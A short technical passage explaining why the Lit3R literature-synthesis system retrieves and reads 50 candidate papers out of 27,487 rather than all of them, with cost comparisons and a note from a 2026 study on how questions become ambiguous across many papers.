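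A system that writes from a collection of thousands of papers has to select which ones to read. *Lit3R*'s collection has 27,487 papers. At 9,000 tokens each, they would fill a million-token input almost 250 times, and reading them all for one question would cost about $186 at GPT-5.4 mini's price. *Lit3R* instead uses retrieval to choose 50 candidate papers, has a model read each one separately to find the relevant passages, and combines the findings from those with valid evidence. Reading 50 papers of that length would cost about 34 cents.

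Questions are also harder to interpret when there are many papers. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) used 1,005 questions that people had written about individual papers. "What evaluation metrics were used?" becomes ambiguous when there are eleven papers instead of one, so the study added a cue to each question to identify the paper. A card generator has the same problem when it needs the training data of a base model. It has to find the right paper before it can choose between reading all of it and retrieving a few chunks.
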